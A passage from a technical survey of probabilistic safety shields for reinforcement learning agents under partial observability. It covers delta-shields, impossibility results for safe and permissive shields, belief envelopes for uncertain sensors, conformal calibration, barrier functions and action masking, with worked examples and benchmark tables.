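| up to 0.9990 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.097% | 1.9% |

To guarantee a total risk of at most 5% over 20 rounds, the designer needs a threshold of $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 0.9974, which requires a lead of four. Reducing the risk takes little extra listening in this problem, since two more agreeing sounds cut the risk of an opening about thirtyfold. But the designer has to know the number of rounds in advance, and no fixed threshold below 1 can guarantee a limit on total risk over an unlimited number of rounds.

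A shield that limits total risk must store how much risk the agent has already taken, separately from the belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the hidden state, but it does not include this total. After each opening, the belief returns to even odds, whether the agent has taken the risk once or nineteen times.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

A fixed threshold has another weakness, which is that in some situations every action is risky and the shield blocks them all. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. They work with fully observed models. For each action $a$ in a state, they compute $v(a)$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. Their $\delta$-shield allows $a$ if

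$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a').$$

The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$ and every action when $\delta = 0$. When $\delta = 0.5$, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has an action to take. But if that action carries no risk, the shield is again strict and allows only zero-risk actions for any $\delta$ above 0. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk instead of their ratio.

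Jansen and colleagues calculate risk over a limited number of future steps, because over an unlimited future the probability of harm is often 1, whatever the agent does. They tested the shield with a 10-step horizon on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning agent won 4% of its 300 training games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the figures were 1% and 7%. With four ghosts the agent never won either way, although the shield raised its average score. A 10-step horizon was too short to show that several ghosts would surround the player.

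The value $v(a)$ assumes that the agent will act safely from then on, but the shield does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can still cause harm with high probability. They consider a shield that assumes the worst about later choices, but note that it may block every action.

Heck and colleagues give an example of how the risks of locally acceptable choices add up. A robot must cross three stretches of ground while keeping its total probability of crashing at or below 20%. On each of the first two, it can take either a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a safe detour. The third carries an unavoidable 10% chance of crashing.

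- With two detours, the total risk is 0.1.
- With one shortcut, it is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is within the limit.
- With both shortcuts, it is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which exceeds it.

At each shortcut, the $\delta$-shield compares the shortcut's risk, 0.19, with the lowest available risk, 0.10. If $\delta$ is at most about 0.53, the shield allows both shortcuts, and the robot can exceed the limit by taking both. If $\delta$ is higher, it blocks both, although taking one would be acceptable. No value of $\delta$ allows exactly one, because the shield keeps no record of what the robot did on the first stretch.

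Recent shields deliberately keep the weakness of ignoring risk already taken. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows an action if some continuation stays safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that come close to it. It doesn't track past risk because doing so would make the computation too hard. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk.

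### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Keeping a record of past risk solves the robot's problem, but it does not solve the problem in general. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can always keep the probability of harm below a bound and also leave every safe policy alone. The theorem has these premises:

- **The model.** The shield has a correct MDP and sees the true state at every step.
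- **The bound.** A number $\nu$, strictly between 0 and 1, limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state. This probability covers all the ways in which a run from the starting state could go.
- **The shield.** At each step it receives the history and the agent's current choice, and it passes or replaces that choice. It may remember everything that has happened, but it has no access to what the agent would do in situations that this run has not reached.
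- **Safety.** Whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results from shielding keeps the probability of harm at or below $\nu$.
- **Permissiveness.** If a policy already keeps the probability of harm at or below $\nu$, the shield never changes any of its choices.

For every such $\nu$, there is a small model in which no shield satisfies both safety and permissiveness. In the proof for $\nu = 0.5$, the agent enters one of two branches, each with probability 0.5. On either branch, it can take a safe action or a risky one that always ends in harm. A policy that takes the risky action on either branch alone does harm with probability 0.5, so it is safe by this standard. A policy that takes it on both branches always does harm.

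Suppose the agent reaches the first branch and proposes the risky action. If the shield replaces this action, it interferes with the policy that is risky only on the first branch, so it is not permissive. If the shield allows the action, it must replace the risky action on the second branch, because otherwise it would allow the policy that is risky on both. But then it interferes with the policy that is risky only on the second branch. To avoid both failures, the shield would need information about what the agent would have done on the other branch, which the history does not contain.

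For other bounds, the proof adds a first step with fixed risks. With $\nu = 0.1$, for instance, the first step could cause harm with probability 0.05, lead to the two branches with probability 0.1, and otherwise end safely. The total probability of harm is then exactly 0.1 if one branch is risky and 0.15 if both are.

The conflict disappears when $\nu = 0$. A total risk of zero requires zero risk on every branch, so the shield can check each branch separately. The original shields for fully observed models are therefore both safe and fully permissive. The argument also wouldn't apply to a shield that could examine the agent's whole policy in advance, but shields are useful largely because they don't need to do this and work even while the policy is changing during training.

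The obstacle remains under partial observation because an MDP is a POMDP in which each observation identifies the state. A method that gave every POMDP a safe and fully permissive shield would also give one to the two-branch model, which the proof rules out.

The two-door problem shows the same conflict when the state is hidden. With a single round and a 10% limit on the probability of opening the hazardous door, an agent that always opens a door after the first sound exceeds the limit, because it is wrong 15% of the time. A second agent opens a door after the first sound only if that sound comes from the left, and otherwise waits until one side leads by two. Its risk is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.030$, or about 9%, which is within the limit. Its mirror image has the same risk. When an agent hears one sound from the left and proposes to open the right door, the shield cannot distinguish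 the 9% agent from the 15% agent.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield observes only one branch, so it must rely on an assumption about the others. Heck and colleagues define two shields based on opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible wherever the shield is not watching. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of harm from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the lowest achievable probability after choice $d$ in that state. The shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

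$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $s_k$ and $d_k$ are the state and the choice at step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to that point under the choices made. It allows a choice as long as the total stays within $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the gap between the limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start $s_0$. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

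For the robot, this budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first shortcut adds 0.09 to the total, so the shield allows it. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the first detour instead, the shield allows the second shortcut. The same rule fails in the two-branch model, where the budget is 0.5. The risky action on either branch uses exactly 0.5, so the shield allows both and harm becomes certain.

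The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the greatest possible risks elsewhere. It adds up how much the agent's choices so far have reduced risk compared with the riskiest choices, and permits risky choices only once this total is large enough to guarantee that the overall risk stays within the limit. The robot's highest possible risk is 0.271, which is 0.071 above the limit, so the shield blocks the first shortcut. The first detour lowers the highest possible risk by 0.081, to 0.19, so the robot may then take the second shortcut. In the two-branch model, the agent has no chance to reduce the risk before it chooses, so this shield never allows a risky action.

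Each shield fully meets one of the two requirements and partly meets the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices along any single run could have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, and it blocks a choice only if the choices so far could have come from an unsafe policy. The $\delta$-shield meets neither of these weaker conditions in general. (Brorholt and colleagues also use the word "optimistic", but for a shield that assumes the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with its data.)

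### Saturated shields

Some shields between these extremes are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated and prove that every MDP has at least one. A model usually has many, and safety alone is not enough to choose among them. In the two-branch model, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the first branch and another allows it only on the second. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the risky action with probability up to 0.3 on the first branch and up to 0.7 on the second.

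Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that produces a complete saturated shield, but they can build safe shields that approach one. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's proposed choices, each recorded with its history. They add a choice to the shield if even the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because accepting a risky choice with no benefit early on can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

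The same procedure works without a log if the shield updates itself between runs. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in the next run. Updating during a run would be faster but unsafe. In the two-branch model, the shield would immediately update to allow the risky action on whichever branch the run reached. Each updated shield would be safe, but the procedure as a whole would allow a policy that is risky on both branches.

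Heck and colleagues tested these shields on two drone-delivery tasks, a slippery corridor, and a power-management problem. The table gives the drone-task results, at a limit of 0.2, for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each cell shows the probability of harm, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Guarantees the limit | Drone task, 1,859 states | Drone task, about 87,000 states |
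|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.240; all | 0.912; all |
| Safest actions only | yes | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | no | 0.240; all | 0.139; 92% |
| Optimistic | no | 0.242; all | 0.586; 97% |
| Built between runs | yes | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |
| Built from a log | yes | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Built from a log, without memory | yes | 0.054; 24% | 0; 16% |

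The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the strict one, and the optimistic shield exceeded the limit in both tasks. All three shields built from the agent's own choices stayed within the limit. The two with memory allowed about 2.6 to 4.6 times as many choices as the strict shield, while the one without memory allowed slightly more in the smaller task and no more in the larger one. In the larger task, the additive $\delta$-shield allowed more choices at a lower risk, but in the smaller one it allowed every choice and exceeded the limit. The designer cannot predict from its definition which of these will happen.

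The two shields with memory did worse when the agent acted at random. In the smaller drone task, they allowed 72% of choices, no more than the strict shield, while the version without memory allowed 81%. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so permissions tied to particular histories probably rarely apply.

### Declaring risk in advance

Another way to deal with the unseen branches is to make the agent commit itself before chance selects one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a risk level $q$ to the current state, starting from the overall limit. With each action $a$, the agent must declare a risk level $\alpha(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. In the simplest case, where the agent does not randomise, the shield accepts the declaration if

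$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha(s') \ge V_{\min}(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has, and the second ensures that it can stay within each level it declares. In the two-branch model, the agent starts with a level of 0.5 and can declare 1 for the first branch and 0 for the second, or the reverse. This allows both safe policies but rules out the policy that is risky on both branches. The result is consistent with the theorem because the declaration gives the shield information about other branches that an ordinary shield lacks.

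Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that bases its choices on the current state and risk level stays within the limit. They also prove that the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the shield has exact values for the lowest achievable risks. But the agent has more to learn because it must choose risk levels as well as actions. In their tests, which included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training but usually learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded one. *ProSh* (2025) uses similar budgets when no model is available and estimates future cost with a learned function. Errors in that function weaken the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 on future costs, the guarantee's allowance for error is 99 times the error.

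A budget of this kind would also suit the two-door problem, where the agent can use one side's lead in the number of sounds as the state. If the total risk over 20 rounds is limited to 5%, an agent with a fixed threshold must wait for a lead of four every time. With a budget, it could open a door at a lead of three in seven rounds and wait for four in the other thirteen, keeping the total risk just under 5%. It would need about ten fewer sounds on average over the 20 rounds, and it could open early in the rounds where time matters most.

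## Shields for sensors with uncertain error rates

The threshold shield in the previous section gives the right answer only if the microphone's accuracy is 0.85. If it is actually 0.75, two agreeing sounds justify a belief of 0.90, but the shield still computes 0.970 and, with a threshold of 0.95, lets the agent open the door. The agent then meets the hazard in 10% of those openings instead of 3%.

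Designers usually estimate such error rates from tests. For a neural network that reads camera images, they collect images labelled with the true state and count how often the network mistakes one state for another. With a limited number of images, they can only narrow each rate to a plausible range. Scarbro and Mangal designed a shield that allows for the whole range. They assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state, so only the sensor is uncertain.

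### From labelled data to intervals

Let $Z(o \mid s)$ be the probability that the sensor reports $o$ in state $s$. If the data contain $n$ examples of state $s$ and the sensor reported $o$ in $k$ of them, the obvious estimate is $k/n$. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have that probability. If the microphone gives 84 correct sounds in 100 tests, the interval is about 0.75 to 0.91.

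Even an error that never occurs in the data gets a confidence interval for its rate. If a network never mistakes one state for another in 100 images, the rate of that error could still be anywhere from 0 to 3.6%. A strict shield built from the raw counts would treat the error as impossible.

The shield's guarantee requires every interval to contain its true rate. The aircraft-taxiing task, called TaxiNet, has 16 states and 16 observations, which makes 256 intervals. If each one misses its true rate with probability at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, then all 256 are correct with probability at least 0.95. Scarbro and Mangal call this overall probability $\lambda$. Adding up the separate chances of a miss is pessimistic, because the intervals for one state come from the same images, but the resulting bound holds however the misses are related.

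The result is an interval POMDP, a POMDP that gives each observation probability as a lower and an upper limit.

### Why the possible beliefs are hard to track

When error rates are given as intervals, each permitted choice of rates leads to its own belief for the same history, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs instead of the single belief that exact rates would give. Scarbro and Mangal also let the rates change from one step to the next, as long as they stay within the intervals. The guarantee then covers a sensor whose error rates vary during a run, and the shield can update its set at each step without going back over the whole history. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) shows that this choice can matter, using a small model in which the best policy and its value both depend on whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or can change.

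The exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complex to track. Predicting the effect of an action keeps a convex set (one without dents or holes) convex, because the operation is linear. The observation update, however, multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain rate and then divides by the total, which can make the set nonconvex. Each corner of the old set can also combine with either end of each interval to produce a new extreme belief, so the number of corners the shield would have to store can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

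### An envelope and a worst-case test

The shield instead keeps a belief envelope, a simpler set that is certain to contain every possible belief. In the version that Scarbro and Mangal tested, the envelope consists of a lowest and a highest probability for each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the shield updates these limits as follows:

1. It takes any belief $b$ in the old envelope and predicts the effect of the action: $y_{s'} = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$.
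2. It multiplies each prediction by a permitted observation probability $w_s$, which gives $u_s = y_s w_s$.
3. It divides by the total, so that the new belief is $b'(s) = u_s / \sum_j u_j$.
4. For each state, it finds the lowest and highest $b'(s)$ over all choices of $b$ and $w$.

The last step would be a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, if it did not contain a product and a division. The shield handles the product by replacing the equation $u_s = y_s w_s$ with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick relaxation. If $y_s$ is at least $L$ and $w_s$ is at least $w^-$, for example, then $(y_s - L)(w_s - w^-) \ge 0$, and multiplying this out gives

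$$u_s \ge w^- y_s + L\,w_s - L\,w^-.$$

The inequalities admit every true product and some false ones, so the new envelope can be too large but never too small. To remove the division, the shield uses the Charnes–Cooper transformation, which rescales all the variables so that $\sum_j u_j$ equals a constant. This does not change the optimum.

The shield then scores each action under the worst belief in the envelope $\hat B$ and allows it if

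$$\min_{b \in \hat B} \phi_a(b) \ge \beta,$$

where $\phi_a(b)$ is the score from the previous section: the probability, under belief $b$, that a shield with perfect perception would allow $a$. Finding this minimum takes one more linear program. An oversized envelope can only lower the score, so it may block a safe action but cannot let an unsafe one through.

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that never change. The current envelope puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor reports $o$, which has a probability of 0.65 to 0.95 in state 1 and 0.10 to 0.50 in state 2. The only other possible report has a probability of 0.10 to 0.30 in state 1 and 0.60 to 0.80 in state 2. Since the two reports must add up to 1 in each state, the intervals for $o$ shrink to 0.7–0.9 and 0.2–0.4. The probability of state 1 is lowest when it starts low, $o$ is as unlikely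 as possible in state 1, and $o$ is as likely as possible in state 2:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538.$$

The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.871.$$

If an action is safe only in state 1, its score is 7/13, and a shield with $\beta = 0.6$ blocks it. A single-belief shield that used the midpoint of every interval would compute a score of 0.727 and allow it.

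### The two doors with an uncertain microphone

Now suppose the designer knows only that the microphone's accuracy lies between 0.75 and 0.90. A sound from the left multiplies the odds that the hazard is on the left by at least 0.75/0.25 = 3 and at most 0.90/0.10 = 9. A sound from the right divides those odds by a number in the same range.

| Sounds heard | Probability that the hazard is on the left, accuracy exactly 0.85 | Lowest, accuracy 0.75–0.90 | Highest, accuracy 0.75–0.90 |
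|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| left, left | 0.970 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| left, left, left, right | 0.970 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

With $\beta = 0.95$, the shield now blocks the right-hand door after two sounds from the left, where the worst case is 0.90, and allows it after three, where the worst case is 0.964. An agent that hears every sound from the same side needs one more sound because of the uncertainty.

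In the worst case, each sound from the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left by only 3 and each sound from the right divides them by 9, so one sound from the right cancels two from the left. This is because the shield allows for accuracy that changes between sounds. If the accuracy were unknown but constant, and the same for both sides, a left sound and a right sound would cancel exactly and return the belief to 0.50, whatever the accuracy was. The agent will still be able to open a door eventually, because the worst-case odds in favour of the true side rise on average whenever the microphone is right more than two thirds of the time.

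### A guarantee that fades with time

Let $C$ be a set of safe states, and suppose that every action the perfect-perception shield allows in $C$ keeps the next state in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. If the agent starts in $C$ and always takes an action that the envelope shield allows, Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with probability at least $\lambda$ over the labelled data,

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

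If the intervals contain the true error rates, the true belief lies inside the envelope. The perfect-perception shield would then allow an action that passes the test with probability at least $\beta$, given the true state. If the shield would allow the action, the next state is safe with probability at least $\gamma$. Each step therefore preserves safety with probability at least $\beta\gamma$, and multiplying over $H$ steps gives the bound $(\beta\gamma)^H$.

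With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound falls from 0.77 after 5 steps to 0.36 after 20 and 0.006 after 100. It is calculated as if the agent took the full permitted risk at every step, although many actions carry much less (listening at the doors carries none). In TaxiNet, where a run lasts 20 steps, 66% of runs with $\beta = 0.95$ avoided failure, compared with the guaranteed 36%. With $\beta = 0.85$, the guarantee was only 4%, but 56.5% avoided failure. The formula is useful for choosing a threshold when runs are short, but it is a poor guide to how often a given system will fail.

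### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields. Three appeared in earlier sections: the memoryless shield, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, and the single-belief shield. The fourth is the envelope shield. The fifth, a sampling shield, tracks up to 500 individual beliefs and tries 100 random choices of error rates at each step. It needs less computation than the envelope shield, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

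All five shields filtered the same controller, a neural network that had learned without a shield to choose actions from its last ten observations and actions. When a shield blocked the controller's choice, a random allowed action replaced it. In each run, the simulator drew one set of error rates from the intervals and kept it fixed. The table shows each shield at the threshold with the fewest failures, over 200 runs. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. The rest ended safely. The brackets after each task's name give its number of states, then its number of different observations.

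| Shield | TaxiNet (16; 16) | Obstacle (50; 3) | CartPole (82; 82) | Refuel (344; 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | not feasible |
| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | not feasible | not feasible |

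The shields hardly differed on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. In TaxiNet and Obstacle (the grid with obstacles), the envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often.

The support-based shield has no winning region in TaxiNet for the same reason as in the two-door problem. The perception network sometimes confuses positions that need opposite corrections, and no steering action is safe in both. In Refuel, the observations hide so much that there were too many reachable supports to list.

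The envelope shield was too slow for CartPole and Refuel. At every step, it solves at least two linear programs per state, each with four or five variables per state. In TaxiNet, that means 32 programs with up to 80 variables, and an average check took 83 milliseconds. In Refuel, it would mean 688 programs with up to 1,720 variables. Computation time also grows with the number of action-observation combinations the shield must handle. CartPole has only 32 more states than Obstacle, but it has 82 observations instead of 3.

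How much the envelope helps depends on the setting. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for error rates that caused as many failures as possible, the envelope shield failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. In a second TaxiNet experiment, also with harmful error rates, they varied the interval width. At the best settings, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%. Few designers would accept so many more stuck runs to avoid so few failures. A stricter threshold was not reliably safer. In the main TaxiNet experiment, the envelope shield failed in 25.5% of runs with $\beta = 0.90$ and 34% with $\beta = 0.95$, a difference barely distinguishable from chance over 200 runs.

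The ranking also changes if the designer picks the threshold with the most safe runs. The single-belief shield then does best in TaxiNet (63% safe, against 53% for the envelope) and in Obstacle (42% against 31%). In Refuel, the memoryless shield has 97% safe runs at $\beta = 0.50$, against 62% for the single-belief shield and 18.5% for the sampling shield. The memoryless shield assumes at every step that all states are equally likely, and because the observations hide the danger, most actions look safe enough to pass. A shield with memory infers that fuel may be running low or an obstacle may be close, and it often blocks every action. The comparison includes no unshielded runs, so it does not show how much of the 97% is due to the controller alone.

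### Conformal calibration

The envelope requires an error rate for every state-observation pair. Conformal prediction needs only a set of held-out cases and a score that measures how wrong the system was in each one.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain the method with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, and the score is the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path. The designer computes this score for $N$ recorded walks, sorts the scores, and takes the $k$-th smallest as a safety radius, where

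$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the next walk comes from the same source as the recordings, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the radius with probability at least 95%. The argument needs no model of pedestrians. It does require the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities.

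*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) applies this idea to perception. A network assigns a probability to each state, and calibration turns its single best guess into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if a perfect-perception shield would allow it in every state in the set. A strict shield uses the same rule but checks every state possible given the history, instead of only those plausible given one image.

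The conformal shield was tested in a simulated aircraft taxiing task. The camera data were 5,500 images from a small robot that stood in for the aircraft, with 15% set aside for calibration. The chances of failing and of getting stuck were then calculated for runs of up to 30 steps. At 95% confidence, the conformal shield completed more runs than a shield that used the network's best guess. Higher confidence produced larger sets of possible states, which reduced failures but blocked so many actions that fewer runs finished.

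Scarbro and Mangal compared this method with their own shields on the same simulated images. The conformal shield failed least often at 99.5% confidence, where it failed in 12.5% of 20-step runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The envelope shield, at its own lowest-failure setting, failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, 38%, while the conformal shield completed at most 25%.

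Two features of the conformal shield help explain these results. It ignores earlier images, so it cannot use them to rule out states in its current set. Its 95% coverage also applies to a single image, so the chance of a miss grows over a run. If misses were independent, sets with exactly 95% coverage would leave out the true state at least once in 64% of 20-step runs.

### When the shield changes the data

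A calibration guarantee holds for cases like those in the calibration data, but a shield changes which cases arise. Suppose a network's sets contain the true state in 97% of images taken near the centreline and 77% of those taken near the edge of the taxiway. If 90% of the calibration images were taken near the centreline, overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.77 = 0.95$. If the shielded aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, coverage drops to 0.87.

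Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their calibration data would match an agent that acts at random without a shield. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave the procedure and the proof of a safety guarantee to future work. The comparison with the envelope shield does not test the objection, because it assumes that the distribution stays the same.

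The interval POMDP avoids this problem because it stores a separate error rate for each state, and visiting a state more often does not change how often the sensor misreads it. But each state in TaxiNet covers a range of positions, so a controller that keeps to one end of the range could still change the rate. Fog or a new camera could also push the rates outside their intervals.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting how far each change of policy can shift the data. A smaller safety radius leads to bolder driving, which may change how a pedestrian walks. Each round of their method runs the current policy, recalibrates the radius, and adds a margin for the next policy. The margin is proportional to the change in the car's planned actions, multiplied by a bound on how strongly the pedestrian can respond. The guarantee then carries over to each new policy, but the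 designer must know this bound and have a safe initial radius.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, calibrate the error radius with the safety filter already running. They recorded 500 simulated runs of a vehicle avoiding obstacles using noisy position readings, and planned to repeat the calibration until the radius settled. In this example, the control inputs cancel out of the estimation error, so the filter could not affect it.

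Their method also avoids the decay of $(\beta\gamma)^H$. The score for a run is its largest estimation error at any sampled moment, so one calibration covers the whole run. They enlarge the obstacles by the resulting radius, plus a margin for error growth between samples, and prove that the true position stays safe for the full 5 seconds with probability at least 95%. However, each complete run counts as only one calibration case, the designer must know the true state throughout those runs, and the guarantee ends after 5 seconds.

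### Barrier functions for continuous systems

The filter of Jahanshahi and Chen is a type of control barrier function, a common tool for systems whose positions and controls vary continuously. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly when state $x$ is safe. In a simple version, the filter then requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\,h(x),$$

where $u$ is the control input, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge of the safe region, but it must slow down as it gets closer. If the proposed input breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest input that satisfies it. For a drone flying towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, the drone may fly at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away.

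The rule requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a safety margin for an estimate $\hat x$ with a known maximum error:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - (a + b\,\lVert u \rVert) \ge -\kappa\,h(\hat x).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are proportional to the maximum error, and $b$ matters most for large inputs, whose effects are harder to predict from an uncertain state. If the drone's distance estimate can be wrong by 0.5 metres, its speed limit at an estimated 2 metres drops to 1.5 metres per second. A computer can still find the nearest allowed input quickly, because the new condition is convex. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) introduces a version that does not need the size of the error in advance.

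Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to only one state, so a perfect perception system could always determine the position from the camera images. The two-door problem violates this assumption because the same sound can occur with the hazard on either side.

For such cases, a safety filter can apply the barrier condition to the belief. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) does this for beliefs from an extended Kalman filter, a standard state estimator, and reports running the method on a quadrotor at up to 1,000 control updates per second. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends the method to beliefs of any shape, represented by many sample states called particles. Between two measurements, the safety filter ranks the particles by how close each has come to danger.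 It then requires the barrier condition only for the safest particles, for example the safest 99%. By the conformal ranking argument, the true state stays safe until the next measurement with about that probability.

With a permitted risk of $\delta$ between consecutive measurements, the guarantee over $M$ measurements is $(1-\delta)^M$, which decays like $(\beta\gamma)^H$. It also holds only if a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. In one test, a robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to set $\delta$ to 0.1 because the robot would not have moved with a smaller value. A 10-second run contained 50 measurements, so the guarantee was only $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%. In practice, the robot avoided the forbidden areas in 87 to 97% of runs, depending on the controller's settings.

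A robot with a belief-space filter can also get stuck. In another task, a robot had to reach a goal using only noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna. With a simple controller that headed for the goal, the filter kept the robot safe in 98% of 100 runs, but the robot succeeded in only 5% because its position estimate was never precise enough for it to pass the forbidden area. Vahs and colleagues then added a controller that seeks out informative measurements. With this controller, the robot succeeded in 40% of runs without the filter and 95% with it. Two planners that handled safety, information and the goal in a single search never reached the goal, though they were optimising average reward and average cost, which is a somewhat different problem.

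## Training reinforcement learning agents behind a shield

In the previous section's antenna task, the filter removed dangerous actions but left the robot to find useful ones. When a reinforcement learning agent trains behind a shield, the shield limits which actions the agent can try, so it affects the agent's learning as well as its behavior.

### Masking forbidden actions

The usual way to train behind a pre-shield is masking. A policy network typically gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Masking replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

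Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions that all have a score of 1. Each has probability 0.25, or 0.33 if the third action is masked. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm, which makes rewarded actions more likely, then changes the scores in these proportions:

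- without the mask: +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25;
- with the mask: +0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33.

A training update does not change the score of a masked action, so the agent learns nothing about that action. The update is still a correct policy gradient because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a small strategy game, where an agent had to harvest resources and many actions broke the rules. With masking, the agent earned the full 40 points on all four map sizes, but with penalties it did so only on the smallest map and averaged at most 1 point on the others. They also tried choosing actions with the mask but updating the network as if there were no mask. On the largest map, the agent then needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with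 18% when the updates also used the mask. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) confirms that leaving the mask out of the updates does worse in the full game.

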